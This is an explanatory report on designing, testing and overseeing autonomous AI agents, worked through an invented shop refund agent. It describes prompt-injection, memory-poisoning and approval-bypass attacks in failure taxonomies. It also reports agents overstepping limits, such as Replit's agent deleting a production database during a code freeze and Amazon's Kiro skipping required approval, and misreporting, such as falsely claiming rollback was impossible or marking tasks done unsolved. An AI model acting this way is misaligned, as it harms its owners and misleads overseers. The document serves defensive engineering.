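# Making autonomous AI agents trustworthy: safety, security, privacy and failure from design to retirement

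## What an autonomous agent is and what trusting it requires

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that responds to text with text, pursues a goal over many steps by using other software. It may read files, search the web, send email or move money, and people check its work far less often than it acts. Software agents date from the 1990s, as Raza, Sapkota and colleagues note in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), but the older ones mostly followed scripts or simple rules. Agents built on language models became a large research subject only from 2023, and programmers were the first to adopt them. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic studied nearly a million actions requested by its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of them, and customer service, sales and finance for a few per cent each at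 most.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent. The agent receives a high-level goal from a human principal (a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it gives weight to), breaks the goal into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan. It repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also specifies that human oversight occurs at a frequency "substantially lower than the action frequency". A chatbot that answers one question at a time does not meet this definition.

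Limited supervision also creates risks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a tension between usefulness, which requires an agent to work autonomously, and security, which requires people to keep meaningful control of it. Most of the engineering addresses how much of an agent's safety people can verify without taking away that autonomy.

### How a language model becomes an agent

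By itself, a language model only writes text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step. The model then writes either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something, such as query a database. If it writes a tool call, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

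Take an invented case, the refund agent. A shop uses it to read 1,000 customer emails a day, look up orders, pay about 400 refunds averaging $40, write replies and remember past cases. The shop caps each refund at $200 and the day's total at $25,000. An ordinary day therefore costs $16,000, with $9,000 to spare before the agent reaches the daily cap. One email about a cracked kettle might go as follows:

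1. The scaffold puts the shop's refund policy, a list of available tools and the customer's email into the context.
2. The model writes a tool call asking for the customer's order.
3. The scaffold queries the order database and adds the record to the context: one kettle, $38, delivered four days ago.
4. The model, run again on the longer context, writes a second tool call, to pay $38. The scaffold makes the payment and adds the confirmation.
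5. The model writes a third tool call, to send a reply. Once the scaffold has sent it, the model writes a closing message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of its observations, decisions and actions. This one is short, but Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Codex deals with this by replacing a long history with a condensed version, so later steps may be based on a summary of earlier ones.

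Every action passes through the scaffold, so the model never touches the database or the bank account directly, and ordinary code can block a request whatever the model has written. Inputs have no such separation. The customer's email sits in the same context as the shop's policy, and a model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

An agent may also have memory, which the scaffold stores between tasks and copies into the context when it seems relevant, so the refund agent can consider a customer's earlier claims. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, and often one of them assigns sub-tasks and collects the results.

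Anthropic counts four components in an agent: the model, the harness (which it defines as the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. A well-trained model can still do damage if the harness is badly configured or a tool is too permissive. An assessment of the refund agent therefore has to cover its payment permissions and email account as well as the model, and a supplier's tests of the model alone leave out most of this.

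### Why a model error costs more here

When a chatbot gives a false answer, a person usually has the chance to notice before anything happens. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares three incidents that show how this protection disappears. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, who could close the window. In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Also in 2025, Amazon gave its Kiro agent a bug to fix. Running with an Amazon engineer's high-level permissions, Kiro skipped the required two-person approval for production changes and caused an outage of about thirteen hours in a cloud service in mainland China, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

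Wang and colleagues conclude from 695 documented incidents that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does before a human is next involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model can fail differently on the same task if it is configured differently. The incidents come from two public repositories that draw on media reports, so they are good evidence of how agents fail but not a reliable measure of how often.

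Errors also spread along a trajectory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a minor early mistake can lead to high-impact actions, because each later step assumes the earlier ones were correct. Suppose the refund agent misreads a delivery date. It pays a refund the policy does not allow, tells the customer that the claim was valid, and saves a note that this customer qualifies for late returns. When the same customer makes another claim, the agent starts from that false note, and nothing in the new email would reveal the mistake.

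Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic measured how often people intervene in the work of Claude Code, its coding agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

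That reading is plausible for a programmer sitting at a screen, but it fits poorly with the refund agent, which starts work whenever an email arrives. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, identifies six that businesses can set up to run on such triggers with no person involved during the task. Anthropic's figures for its wider customer base also suggest that the reading doesn't apply generally. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where an unnoticed error is presumably more likely.

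The study also found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that average comes mostly from work unlike the refund agent's. The study's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, which the refund agent does hundreds of times a day. The data also came from one company's traffic, and that company's own model classified it one tool call at a time.

The same model can operate with different degrees of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, how far an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, how well it performs on tests. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting of the harness that an operator can adjust for each task and each tool. The shop could let the agent look up any order, pay up to $50 on its own and wait for a clerk before paying more. Claims about "full" autonomy depend heavily on the scale used.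 *Defining AI Agents* holds that no fully autonomous agent is yet in operation, while the *Index* places some deployed business agents at the top level of its scale, where the user only observes.

### Safety, security, privacy and reliability

An agent can fail its owner in several ways that call for different remedies. Qi and colleagues adopt a definition of safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertain inputs, goals and conditions. Suppose a customer writes that a heater smells of burning. The refund agent promptly pays the $60, tells the customer there is no need to send the heater back, and closes the case. Nobody attacked the system and the agent stayed within its spending limits, but a dangerous heater is still in use and no one at the shop knows.

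Security concerns deliberate threats. Here a fraudster sends an email containing a passage disguised as a notice from the shop's finance department, the model follows it, and the agent pays $200 for an order that never existed. The cap on single refunds limits this loss, although it did not help with the heater.

A privacy failure may cost no money. The agent replies to one customer's question about a delivery and discloses the home address of another customer, whose case it had stored in memory. The refund and the rest of the reply may be correct.

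A reliable agent behaves consistently, withstands ordinary disturbances and fails predictably. An agent can succeed on average without being reliable. Suppose two customers send a shop the same complaint about the same product, and the shop's agent refunds one and refuses the other. The agent may still decide 95% of claims correctly over the month, but the shop cannot tell in advance which customers will get the wrong answer.

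The categories overlap in practice. Qi and colleagues group safety with robustness (stable performance under disturbance), and security with privacy, because the two in each pair share many defences. They also warn that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, an agent could consistently apply the same mistaken policy to every customer.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

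Raza and colleagues define trust as a user's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness as whether the system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve it. A user's trust can change while the agent stays the same. If the refund agent runs for six months without a complaint, the manager who used to read fifty of its cases each morning may stop reading them. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

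The rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users is therefore evidence of trust. It may reflect good experience with the agent, but Anthropic also mentions that users stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, and that some of the rise may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

People can also rely on a system less than is warranted, and Anthropic thinks they often do. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest stretches that users let agents run in practice were far shorter. Anthropic concedes that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a task would take a person, and the other on how long the agent ran. A 50% success rate would also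 be a weak reason to let an agent run a payment system unsupervised.

Evidence that an agent is trustworthy is harder to find than evidence that it is skilled. Syed and colleagues call this a "capability-trust gap" because established benchmarks measure whether agents can fix software or navigate websites, but do not by themselves measure whether agents withstand attack or keep to their goal over a long task. Someone has to produce evidence of trustworthiness deliberately, at several points in the agent's life.

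### The lifecycle, from specification to retirement

Syed and colleagues propose an order for doing so, the Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle. It has six phases. Each should produce documents and end in a gate, a set of criteria the agent must meet before work moves on. An agent that fails a gate returns to the preceding phase, and monitoring feeds back into specification. The lifecycle has no phase for shutting an agent down. The refund agent holds payment credentials and customer records that still exist after the decision to stop using it, so the table below adds retirement as a seventh phase.

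| Phase | Evidence it should leave | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Risk assessment; list of principals and their authority; threat model; list of applicable rules | Are the task, its risks and the required oversight clear enough to design for? |
| Design | Architecture; table of tool permissions; memory policy; oversight plan; privacy assessment | Do the responsible people accept these permissions and this plan? |
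| Training | Record of where the training data came from; account of the training method; safety results | Does the model behave acceptably in situations kept out of its training? |
| Evaluation | Reports of deliberate attacks; benchmark results; failure analysis; privacy audit; register of remaining risks | Have the builders resolved every critical failure, and does a responsible party accept the remaining risks? |
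| Deployment | Limits on capabilities; monitoring set-up; incident plan | Can the agent go live, and can its operators reverse the release? |
| Monitoring | Incident logs; periodic evaluations; fresh evaluations after any change of model, tool or policy | Should the agent continue, run under tighter limits or go back for redesign? |
| Retirement (added) | Proof that its credentials no longer work; record of what happened to its memory; list of open cases and their new owners | Has the agent really stopped, and who takes over its duties? |

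Most organizations will buy a model rather than train one, so their evidence for the third phase has to come from the supplier.

The authors call their framework conceptual and say that nobody has tested it in a production deployment. Their worked example is an agent that drafts clinical notes, and a physician must approve every note before it becomes final. It is still unknown how the gates would perform in the hardest situation, where an agent settles hundreds of cases a day without individual review. The framework is useful as a list of documents to ask for, but a complete set would not establish that the refund agent is safe.

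"Lifecycle" has a second meaning in this literature. Qi and colleagues mostly use it for five stages that recur while an agent is running: perceive, plan, act, reflect and learn. The refund agent perceives when it reads an email and an order record, plans when it decides to check the warranty first, and acts when it issues the refund. It reflects if it then compares the refund with the policy, and learns, in a modest sense, when it stores the outcome in memory. They attach controls to these stages, such as filters on incoming text, checks of a plan against written constraints, and permission gates on actions, with logging throughout. They do not insist that every agent has this structure, and their survey also uses "full lifecycle" for the longer span from preparation before deployment to analysis after an incident.

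The refund agent may complete the short cycle in under a minute and repeat it a thousand times a day, whereas the long cycle takes months or years. Decisions in the long cycle determine which checks exist in the short one. For example, the scaffold can block a $250 refund when the agent attempts it because someone set the $200 limit during specification, a designer put it into code outside the model's control, and a tester tried to get past it before the agent went live.

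## Listing the ways an agent can fail

The shop has its $200 limit only because someone foresaw an overpayment. Builders therefore need a written list of the ways their agent could fail before they decide on its permissions, defences and tests. Several groups have published taxonomies, or classified lists, of agent failures. These cover agents in general, so the shop still has to work out which failures apply to its own payments, replies and records, and add those the taxonomies leave out.

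### Working through the components

Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century. An analyst takes each component and asks what could go wrong with it, what would happen as a result, and how anyone would notice. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt the method to AI. For each failure, they record the causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could prevent it or limit its effects. They look for failures in memory, human procedures and the connections between programs, as well as in the model.

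The refund agent's components are the incoming mail, the order database, the model, the payment tool, the reply tool, the memory and the clerk who handles exceptions. The payment tool can fail when the payment company is slow to confirm a refund, such as the $38 for the cracked kettle. If the scaffold treats the payment as failed after thirty seconds and sends it again, the customer receives the money twice. The model receives one confirmation, the customer may not report the extra payment, and the shop finds out when it compares its refunds with its bank statement. A unique reference number on each refund would let the payment company reject the repeat.

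Pan and colleagues also sort failures into four levels. One incident can involve all four, and each level calls for a different repair. In the kettle case, the slow confirmation is a component failure. The unchecked retry is a failure of the agent's operational loop. Paying more than the refund policy allows is a failure of conduct, which covers breaches of authorisation, honesty and privacy. If nobody is responsible for comparing the accounts, governance has failed too.

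The analyst also has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues include unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so a correct refund would be a failure if the agent read records it had no permission to open. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. A shop that measured only the share of claims settled automatically would count the refund as a success and the handover as a failure.

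To prioritise a long list of failures, traditional FMEA scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to give a risk priority number. Suppose the shop gives the double payment 3, 5 and 4, which makes 60. The agent's failure to warn anyone when it refunds the heater that smells of burning might get 10, 1 and 6, which also makes 60. Few people would consider the two equally urgent. Each score is only a ranking, and multiplying rankings can give a rare but catastrophic failure too low a priority.

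Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, also assess probability and exposure, but they use severity to decide who has to look at a failure. They adapt four levels from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff periodically sample marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones. On this scale, the heater failure comes first even if it rarely happens.

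Before launch, likelihood scores are guesses, and the shop should label them that way. Published incidents help little because, as Pan and colleagues point out, an account of a failure can suggest causes but gives no rate unless someone also recorded how much the system was used. Once the refund agent is running, the shop knows how many refunds it has handled and can calculate a rate. For example, three double payments in a month of about 12,000 refunds would be one in 4,000.

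### Lists built from attacks

Security specialists wrote the best-known lists. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published its first taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft, the team catalogued failures from its internal testing, refined the list with other groups across the company and interviewed outside developers. In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues list 27 failure modes, 16 of which are security failures and the rest safety failures. They also separate the failures that are new to agents from those already known from other AI systems.

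Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis and illustrate each entry with a scenario. However, they do not score how likely each failure is, and they discuss detection in a general passage on logging rather than for each entry. The shop would have to fill in the likelihood and detection columns itself.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which accompanied version 2.0 in June 2026, describes the first version as largely forward-looking. Twelve months of attacks on deployed agents then confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and turned up failures that the team had not anticipated. Version 2.0 adds seven failure modes:

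- Agentic supply chain compromise: an outside component, such as a tool description, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour without altering any code.
- Goal hijacking: hostile instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without taking over the agent completely.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent coordinating the work does not check.
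- Visual attack on a computer-use agent: an agent that works through a graphical screen obeys instructions in images or text that look harmless to people, or that people cannot see.
- Session context contamination: material planted early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself.
- MCP and plugin abuse: an attacker exploits the trust that agents place in connected tools, including those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.
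- Capability disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for human approval, which helps an attacker plan.

The refund agent works alone, so no other agent can mislead it about permissions. The visual attack could still apply even though the agent doesn't operate a screen, because customers send photographs of broken goods, and Microsoft includes instructions embedded in images that an agent has to interpret. Microsoft advises asking, for each failure mode, whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. It warns against treating the taxonomy as a compliance checklist.

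The announcement gives frequencies in words. For example, it reports that testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" but not how many times they tried. Even exact counts would measure how often skilled attackers succeed, not how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

The other widely used list comes from OWASP (2025), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes free security guidance. It released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work and input from over 100 contributors. The ten entries, as summarised in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, are:

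1. goal hijacking
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identities and privileges
4. compromised outside components
5. unexpected code execution
6. poisoned memory or context
7. insecure messages between agents
8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

Much of OWASP's list overlaps with Microsoft's taxonomy. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because Pete Bryan, who led the first version of Microsoft's taxonomy, and his co-author Daniel Jones both served on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list.

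### Failures with no attacker

OWASP's Top 10 is a reasonable list of security risks, but it is misleading when a builder treats it as a complete list of the ways an agent can fail. Several of its entries can occur without an attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), an agent may misuse a tool because a request was ambiguous, reuse someone's credentials unintentionally, or pass an error on to other agents. Yet titles with words like "exploitation" and "abuse" suggest an intruder, so a team that believes it has kept intruders out may cross those entries off.

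The definition of a failure can have the same effect. Bryan and colleagues define resource exhaustion as something a hostile person causes, and their example is a crafted prompt that makes a system call one of its agents 100,000 times. Syed and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests to other software, with no attacker involved. The refund agent could get into such a loop if it kept searching for an order number that a customer had mistyped. A limit on searches per email would work whatever the cause, but a filter for hostile text would not help in this case.

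The division between safety and security also doesn't reliably separate accidents from attacks. Bryan and colleagues classify "excessive agency" as a security failure, but their example is an accident. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. The update did little to balance the coverage of accidents and attacks, since all seven of its additions are attacks or weaknesses that help an attacker.

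Syed and colleagues drew a broader list from published research and sorted it into five dimensions of trust: safety, alignment with human intentions, transparency, privacy and governance. Most of their twelve examples need no attacker, so a security test might miss failures like the following. One agent, told to remove old files, deletes active ones because their names contain the word "old". Another marks a task complete without solving it, and a third gives investment advice without a disclosure that the law requires.

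Syed and colleagues rate five of the examples critical and seven high. They say the ratings are their own judgement, have not been empirically validated, and assume a typical high-stakes setting. Because no example is rated below high, the ratings cannot help a team decide what to fix first. The four criteria behind them are more useful: how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had at the time, and whether someone could detect the failure before it did harm.

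The best source of evidence about ordinary software faults is *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), a study of resolved problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. Filtering, done partly with a language model, left 13,602 items. The researchers drew a random sample of 385 that kept the original mix of frameworks, libraries, tools and finished applications. Two of them read the sample in batches of 25 and identified 34 types of fault, building the categories from what they found instead of starting with an existing scheme.

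The most common root cause, at 28.0% by their figures, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format the next one expected. Changes in the outside software a project depended on accounted for 21.9%, difficulty tracking the agent's state for 14.1%, and changes in language model interfaces for 11.6%. Some of these faults would cost a shop money directly. In one project, a wrong setting caused the whole process to run several times, duplicating the tool calls.

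A format mismatch can be harder to spot than a crash. Suppose an update to the shop's order database renames the field for the delivery date. The refund agent finds no date, concludes that the parcels never arrived, and refunds customers who already have their goods. Every refund comes with a sensible explanation, because the model has reasoned correctly from incomplete data.

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 practitioners, and 83.8% said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. Some suggested adding failures of meaning and coordination problems between agents, which have their own taxonomy. The sample of 385 problems is also biased, because it contains only those that developers noticed, reported and fixed, and just 37 came from finished applications. Odd behaviour by the agent was the symptom in only 6.8% of cases. That is poor evidence that models rarely misjudge things,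 since a bad refund decision, for example, produces no error message and would seldom lead to a bug report.

Software faults can also conceal a model's mistakes. Boston and colleagues ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on 120 sets of invented documents, some with planted errors. The agent had known defects in how its parts were connected, and its monitors could not distinguish the documents with planted errors from the clean ones. A test of one unfinished system cannot establish how common this is, but it suggests that the shop should make sure order data reach the model intact before measuring how well the model judges claims.

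### Separating source, failure and harm

Many lists also mix causes with consequences. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives the example of lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of risk, although prompt injection is the cause and unauthorised access is what the agent does as a result. A single incident can involve both, so a team using such a list may count it twice or disagree about where it belongs.

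*AgentDoG* classifies each incident separately by source of risk, failure mode and real-world harm, with eight sources, eleven failure modes and ten kinds of harm. When the forged notice from the finance department persuades the refund agent to pay $200, the source is indirect prompt injection, because the hostile instruction arrived in material the agent was reading as part of its work. The failure is an unconfirmed action, and the harm is financial. Separating the three is useful because different controls work at different points. Filtering incoming email targets the source, checking for a matching order prevents the failure, and the cap limits the harm even if the other two controls miss something.

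Even in this scheme, six of the eight sources of failure are attacks, through either hostile instructions or malicious or compromised tools. The other two are unreliable information and the agent's internal failures, a single category that covers invented facts, bad reasoning and choosing the wrong tool. A payment that times out doesn't clearly fit any of the eight, so the shop needs to add ordinary software faults as a source.

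### A failure table for the refund agent

The table below applies this separation to the refund agent. "User" here means the customer, although the agent acts for the shop.

| Failure | Source | Mechanism | Harm | Can the shop reverse it? | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for an order that never existed | Attacker | The model obeys a forged finance notice in an email | Up to $200 per refund and $25,000 a day | Rarely, once the fraudster has moved the money | A daily check finds a refund with no matching order |
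| False promise saved in memory | Attacker or user | A customer writes that staff agreed to accept late returns, and the agent saves this as a fact | Repeated refunds outside the policy | Partly: the shop can delete the note but may not recover the money | The note has no matching staff record |
| Refund on someone else's order | User | The customer mistypes the order number, and the agent does not compare names | About $40 to the wrong person, and nothing to the claimant | Usually, by paying the claimant and asking for the first payment back | The sender and the name on the order differ, or the claimant writes again |
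| Dangerous heater left in use | Model | The model treats a smell of burning as a routine complaint | Fire or injury | No | Payment records look normal, so someone has to search or read closed cases |
| Double payment | Ordinary software fault | The scaffold repeats a payment after a slow confirmation | About $40 each time | Often, if the customer cooperates | The bank statement has two payments for one refund |
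| Another customer's address disclosed | Ordinary software fault | The memory search matches on surname alone and puts the wrong case into the context | Loss of privacy, and possibly danger to that customer | No | The reply contains an address that is not on the sender's order |

Only the forged notice definitely requires an attacker. The shop cannot reverse two of the failures, the heater and the address. Both may involve little or no money paid in error, so spending caps do not protect against them. A team that ranked its list by financial loss would put both near the bottom.

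The cap may also fail to contain the double payments. Suppose the payment company is slow all day and every refund goes out twice. If the scaffold counts each payment when it sends it, the agent reaches the $25,000 cap after $12,500 of genuine refunds and $12,500 of duplicates, and about 88 customers are left waiting. If the scaffold counts a payment only when it receives confirmation, it may miss the first payment of each pair. It would then record an ordinary $16,000 while the shop paid out $32,000, and the cap would never take effect. Reviewing the payment tool component by component should raise the question of which method the scaffold uses.

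The false promise fits two categories. A fraudster may plant it deliberately, which is memory poisoning, the practice of putting false or hostile content into an agent's stored memory so that it affects later sessions. An honest customer may also misremember a phone call and could send an identical email. Bryan and colleagues define memory poisoning as the act of an attacker, so a security team using their definition would record only the fraud. Customer service might record only the misunderstanding, or assume that the security team had dealt with it.

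The shop should keep the false promise as one row with both sources, rate it by the worse of the two, and make one person responsible for it. The control should work without anyone guessing the customer's intent. For example, the scaffold could store a promise only if a staff record confirms it. Intent matters afterwards, when the shop decides whether to send the customer an explanation or open a fraud investigation.

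Changes to the agent can make the table out of date. Pan and colleagues call for documenting and retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. Before the shop lets the agent open customers' photographs, for example, it should add a row for instructions hidden in images.

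## Deciding how much the agent may do and who answers for it

Some failures become much less likely if the agent never gets the task. If ordinary software sends a clerk every email that mentions smoke, burning or injury, the agent has few chances to close the case of the dangerous heater. Before anyone builds the refund agent, the shop has to decide whether the work needs an agent, what the agent may do without asking, and who answers for the results.

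### Whether the task needs an agent

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program a language model controls. At the lowest level, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote, and at the third it chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent, the model also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

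Much of the refund work needs only the second step. The model could read each email and put it in a category such as "arrived damaged", and ordinary code could then look up the order, check the date and price, and pay or decline. A forged finance notice might still lead the model to choose the wrong category, but the code would find no matching order and pay nothing. The fixed program would struggle with a request to return two items from different orders and exchange a third.

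Suppose 300 of the 400 daily refunds fit the fixed program. The agent would then handle the other 100, worth about $4,000, and the shop could set the agent's daily cap a little above that instead of at $25,000. If the shop gives the agent all 400 anyway, it should be able to say what it gains for the larger risk.

### Levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without its user, and name each level after the user's remaining role. The table applies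 these levels to the refund agent, with a clerk as the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request | The clerk settles the claim and asks the agent to summarise the policy |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The agent looks up the order and drafts a reply while the clerk decides the claim |
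| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice or preferences | The agent works through the claim and asks whether a scratch counts as damage |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent pays up to $50 alone and waits for the clerk before paying more |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene | The agent pays every refund within the caps |

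Autonomy is a setting, so the shop does not have to choose a higher level when it gets a better model. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", which for them depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

The difference between levels 4 and 5 can be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent carries a similar risk to a level 5 agent if one careless click is enough to let it do something harmful. A clerk who spent a minute on each of 400 daily refunds would need six hours and forty minutes. At ten seconds each, the clerk would finish in just over an hour but would hardly have time to read the emails.

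Feng and colleagues suggest choosing a level by experiment. Testers first run the agent with no help. If it misses a set success rate, they allow approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches the target. The test would show the shop how much help the agent needs, but not how serious its failures are. An agent that settled 95% of claims correctly on its own could pass at level 5 with a target of 95%, even if the other 5% included every claim about a dangerous heater.

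### Risk as a separate axis

Syed and colleagues sort deployments by the likely consequences of failure, and ask for more evidence as the consequences get worse:

- Critical: failure could cause irreversible harm, as in healthcare or critical infrastructure. They call for formal safety analysis, independent attack testing and a person who can step in before the harm becomes irreversible.
- High: the harm is significant but recoverable, as in managing financial accounts or releasing software. The builders should carry out extensive structured testing and document how people will oversee the agent.
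- Moderate: consequences are limited, as in scheduling or research assistance. Standard tests and automated monitoring are enough.
- Low: people can easily check the results, as with drafts that someone reviews. A light self-assessment will do.

The refund agent's payments belong in the high tier. A complaint about a burning heater belongs in the critical tier, although it arrives in the same inbox and may involve only $60. The shop can treat the whole agent as critical, but keeping safety complaints away from it is much cheaper.

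High autonomy does not always mean high risk. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automated health checks on computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored just 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

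Permission is also a separate setting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines its levels so that an agent may be allowed to take part in an action without being free to complete it alone. In the shop, "may issue refunds" and "may issue refunds without a clerk" would be two decisions. If a team records only the first, whoever configures the scaffold decides the second.

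### Why an instruction is not a limit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

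The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with the product's rollback function. He recovered it manually. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The public account comes largely from Lemkin's posts and the company's response. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, wrongly describes the data loss as permanent.

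When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence, because a model can give a plausible account of its behaviour that does not match the cause. It is easier to establish that the agent could change the live database and that nothing outside the model stopped the deletion. Lemkin's instruction was text in the model's context, and the model could fail to follow it.

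Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The separation limits what the agent can do if the agent has no working credentials for the live database. A planning mode limits the agent only if the scaffold withholds the tools that make changes, because the model could disregard an instruction to plan.

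The refund agent would have the same weakness if its $200 limit appeared only in the policy the model reads and not in the payment code.

### Least agency and the worst day

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Least agency applies the same idea to autonomy, so the agent should decide alone only where the task requires it. Least privilege lets the refund agent read orders, which it needs to do, but not edit them. The agent may also need to refund $38 for a kettle at midnight without a clerk's approval. A $190 claim can probably wait, so least agency would leave it for a clerk in the morning.

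Where a person should step in depends partly on whether an action can be undone. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for repeated agent work and found human approval in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems. It recommends putting the check on the irreversible step, because people too readily trust plans that look plausible. The shop can also make a step easier to reverse. If the scaffold holds each refund for an hour before sending it, a clerk can cancel a bad one before the money leaves.

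Blast radius is the most damage one failure can do before something stops it. It is hard to estimate from average accuracy. For example, suppose 1% of the refund agent's refunds are wrong, and each error is an overpayment of average size. The shop then makes four bad refunds a day and loses $160. But if a fraudster takes complete control of the agent's payments, 125 refunds of $200 each reach the daily cap, so the shop can lose up to $25,000 a day. If nobody notices from Friday to Sunday, it can lose $75,000.

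One such day costs as much as 156 days of ordinary errors. Halving the error rate would save $80 a day but leave the cost of the worst day unchanged. Accuracy still matters, because ordinary errors at $160 a day add up to $58,400 a year, more than the cost of two takeovers that the shop catches within a day. The shop needs both figures, because the cost of ordinary errors affects whether the agent is worth running, and the cost of the worst day affects whether the business could survive the agent's failure.

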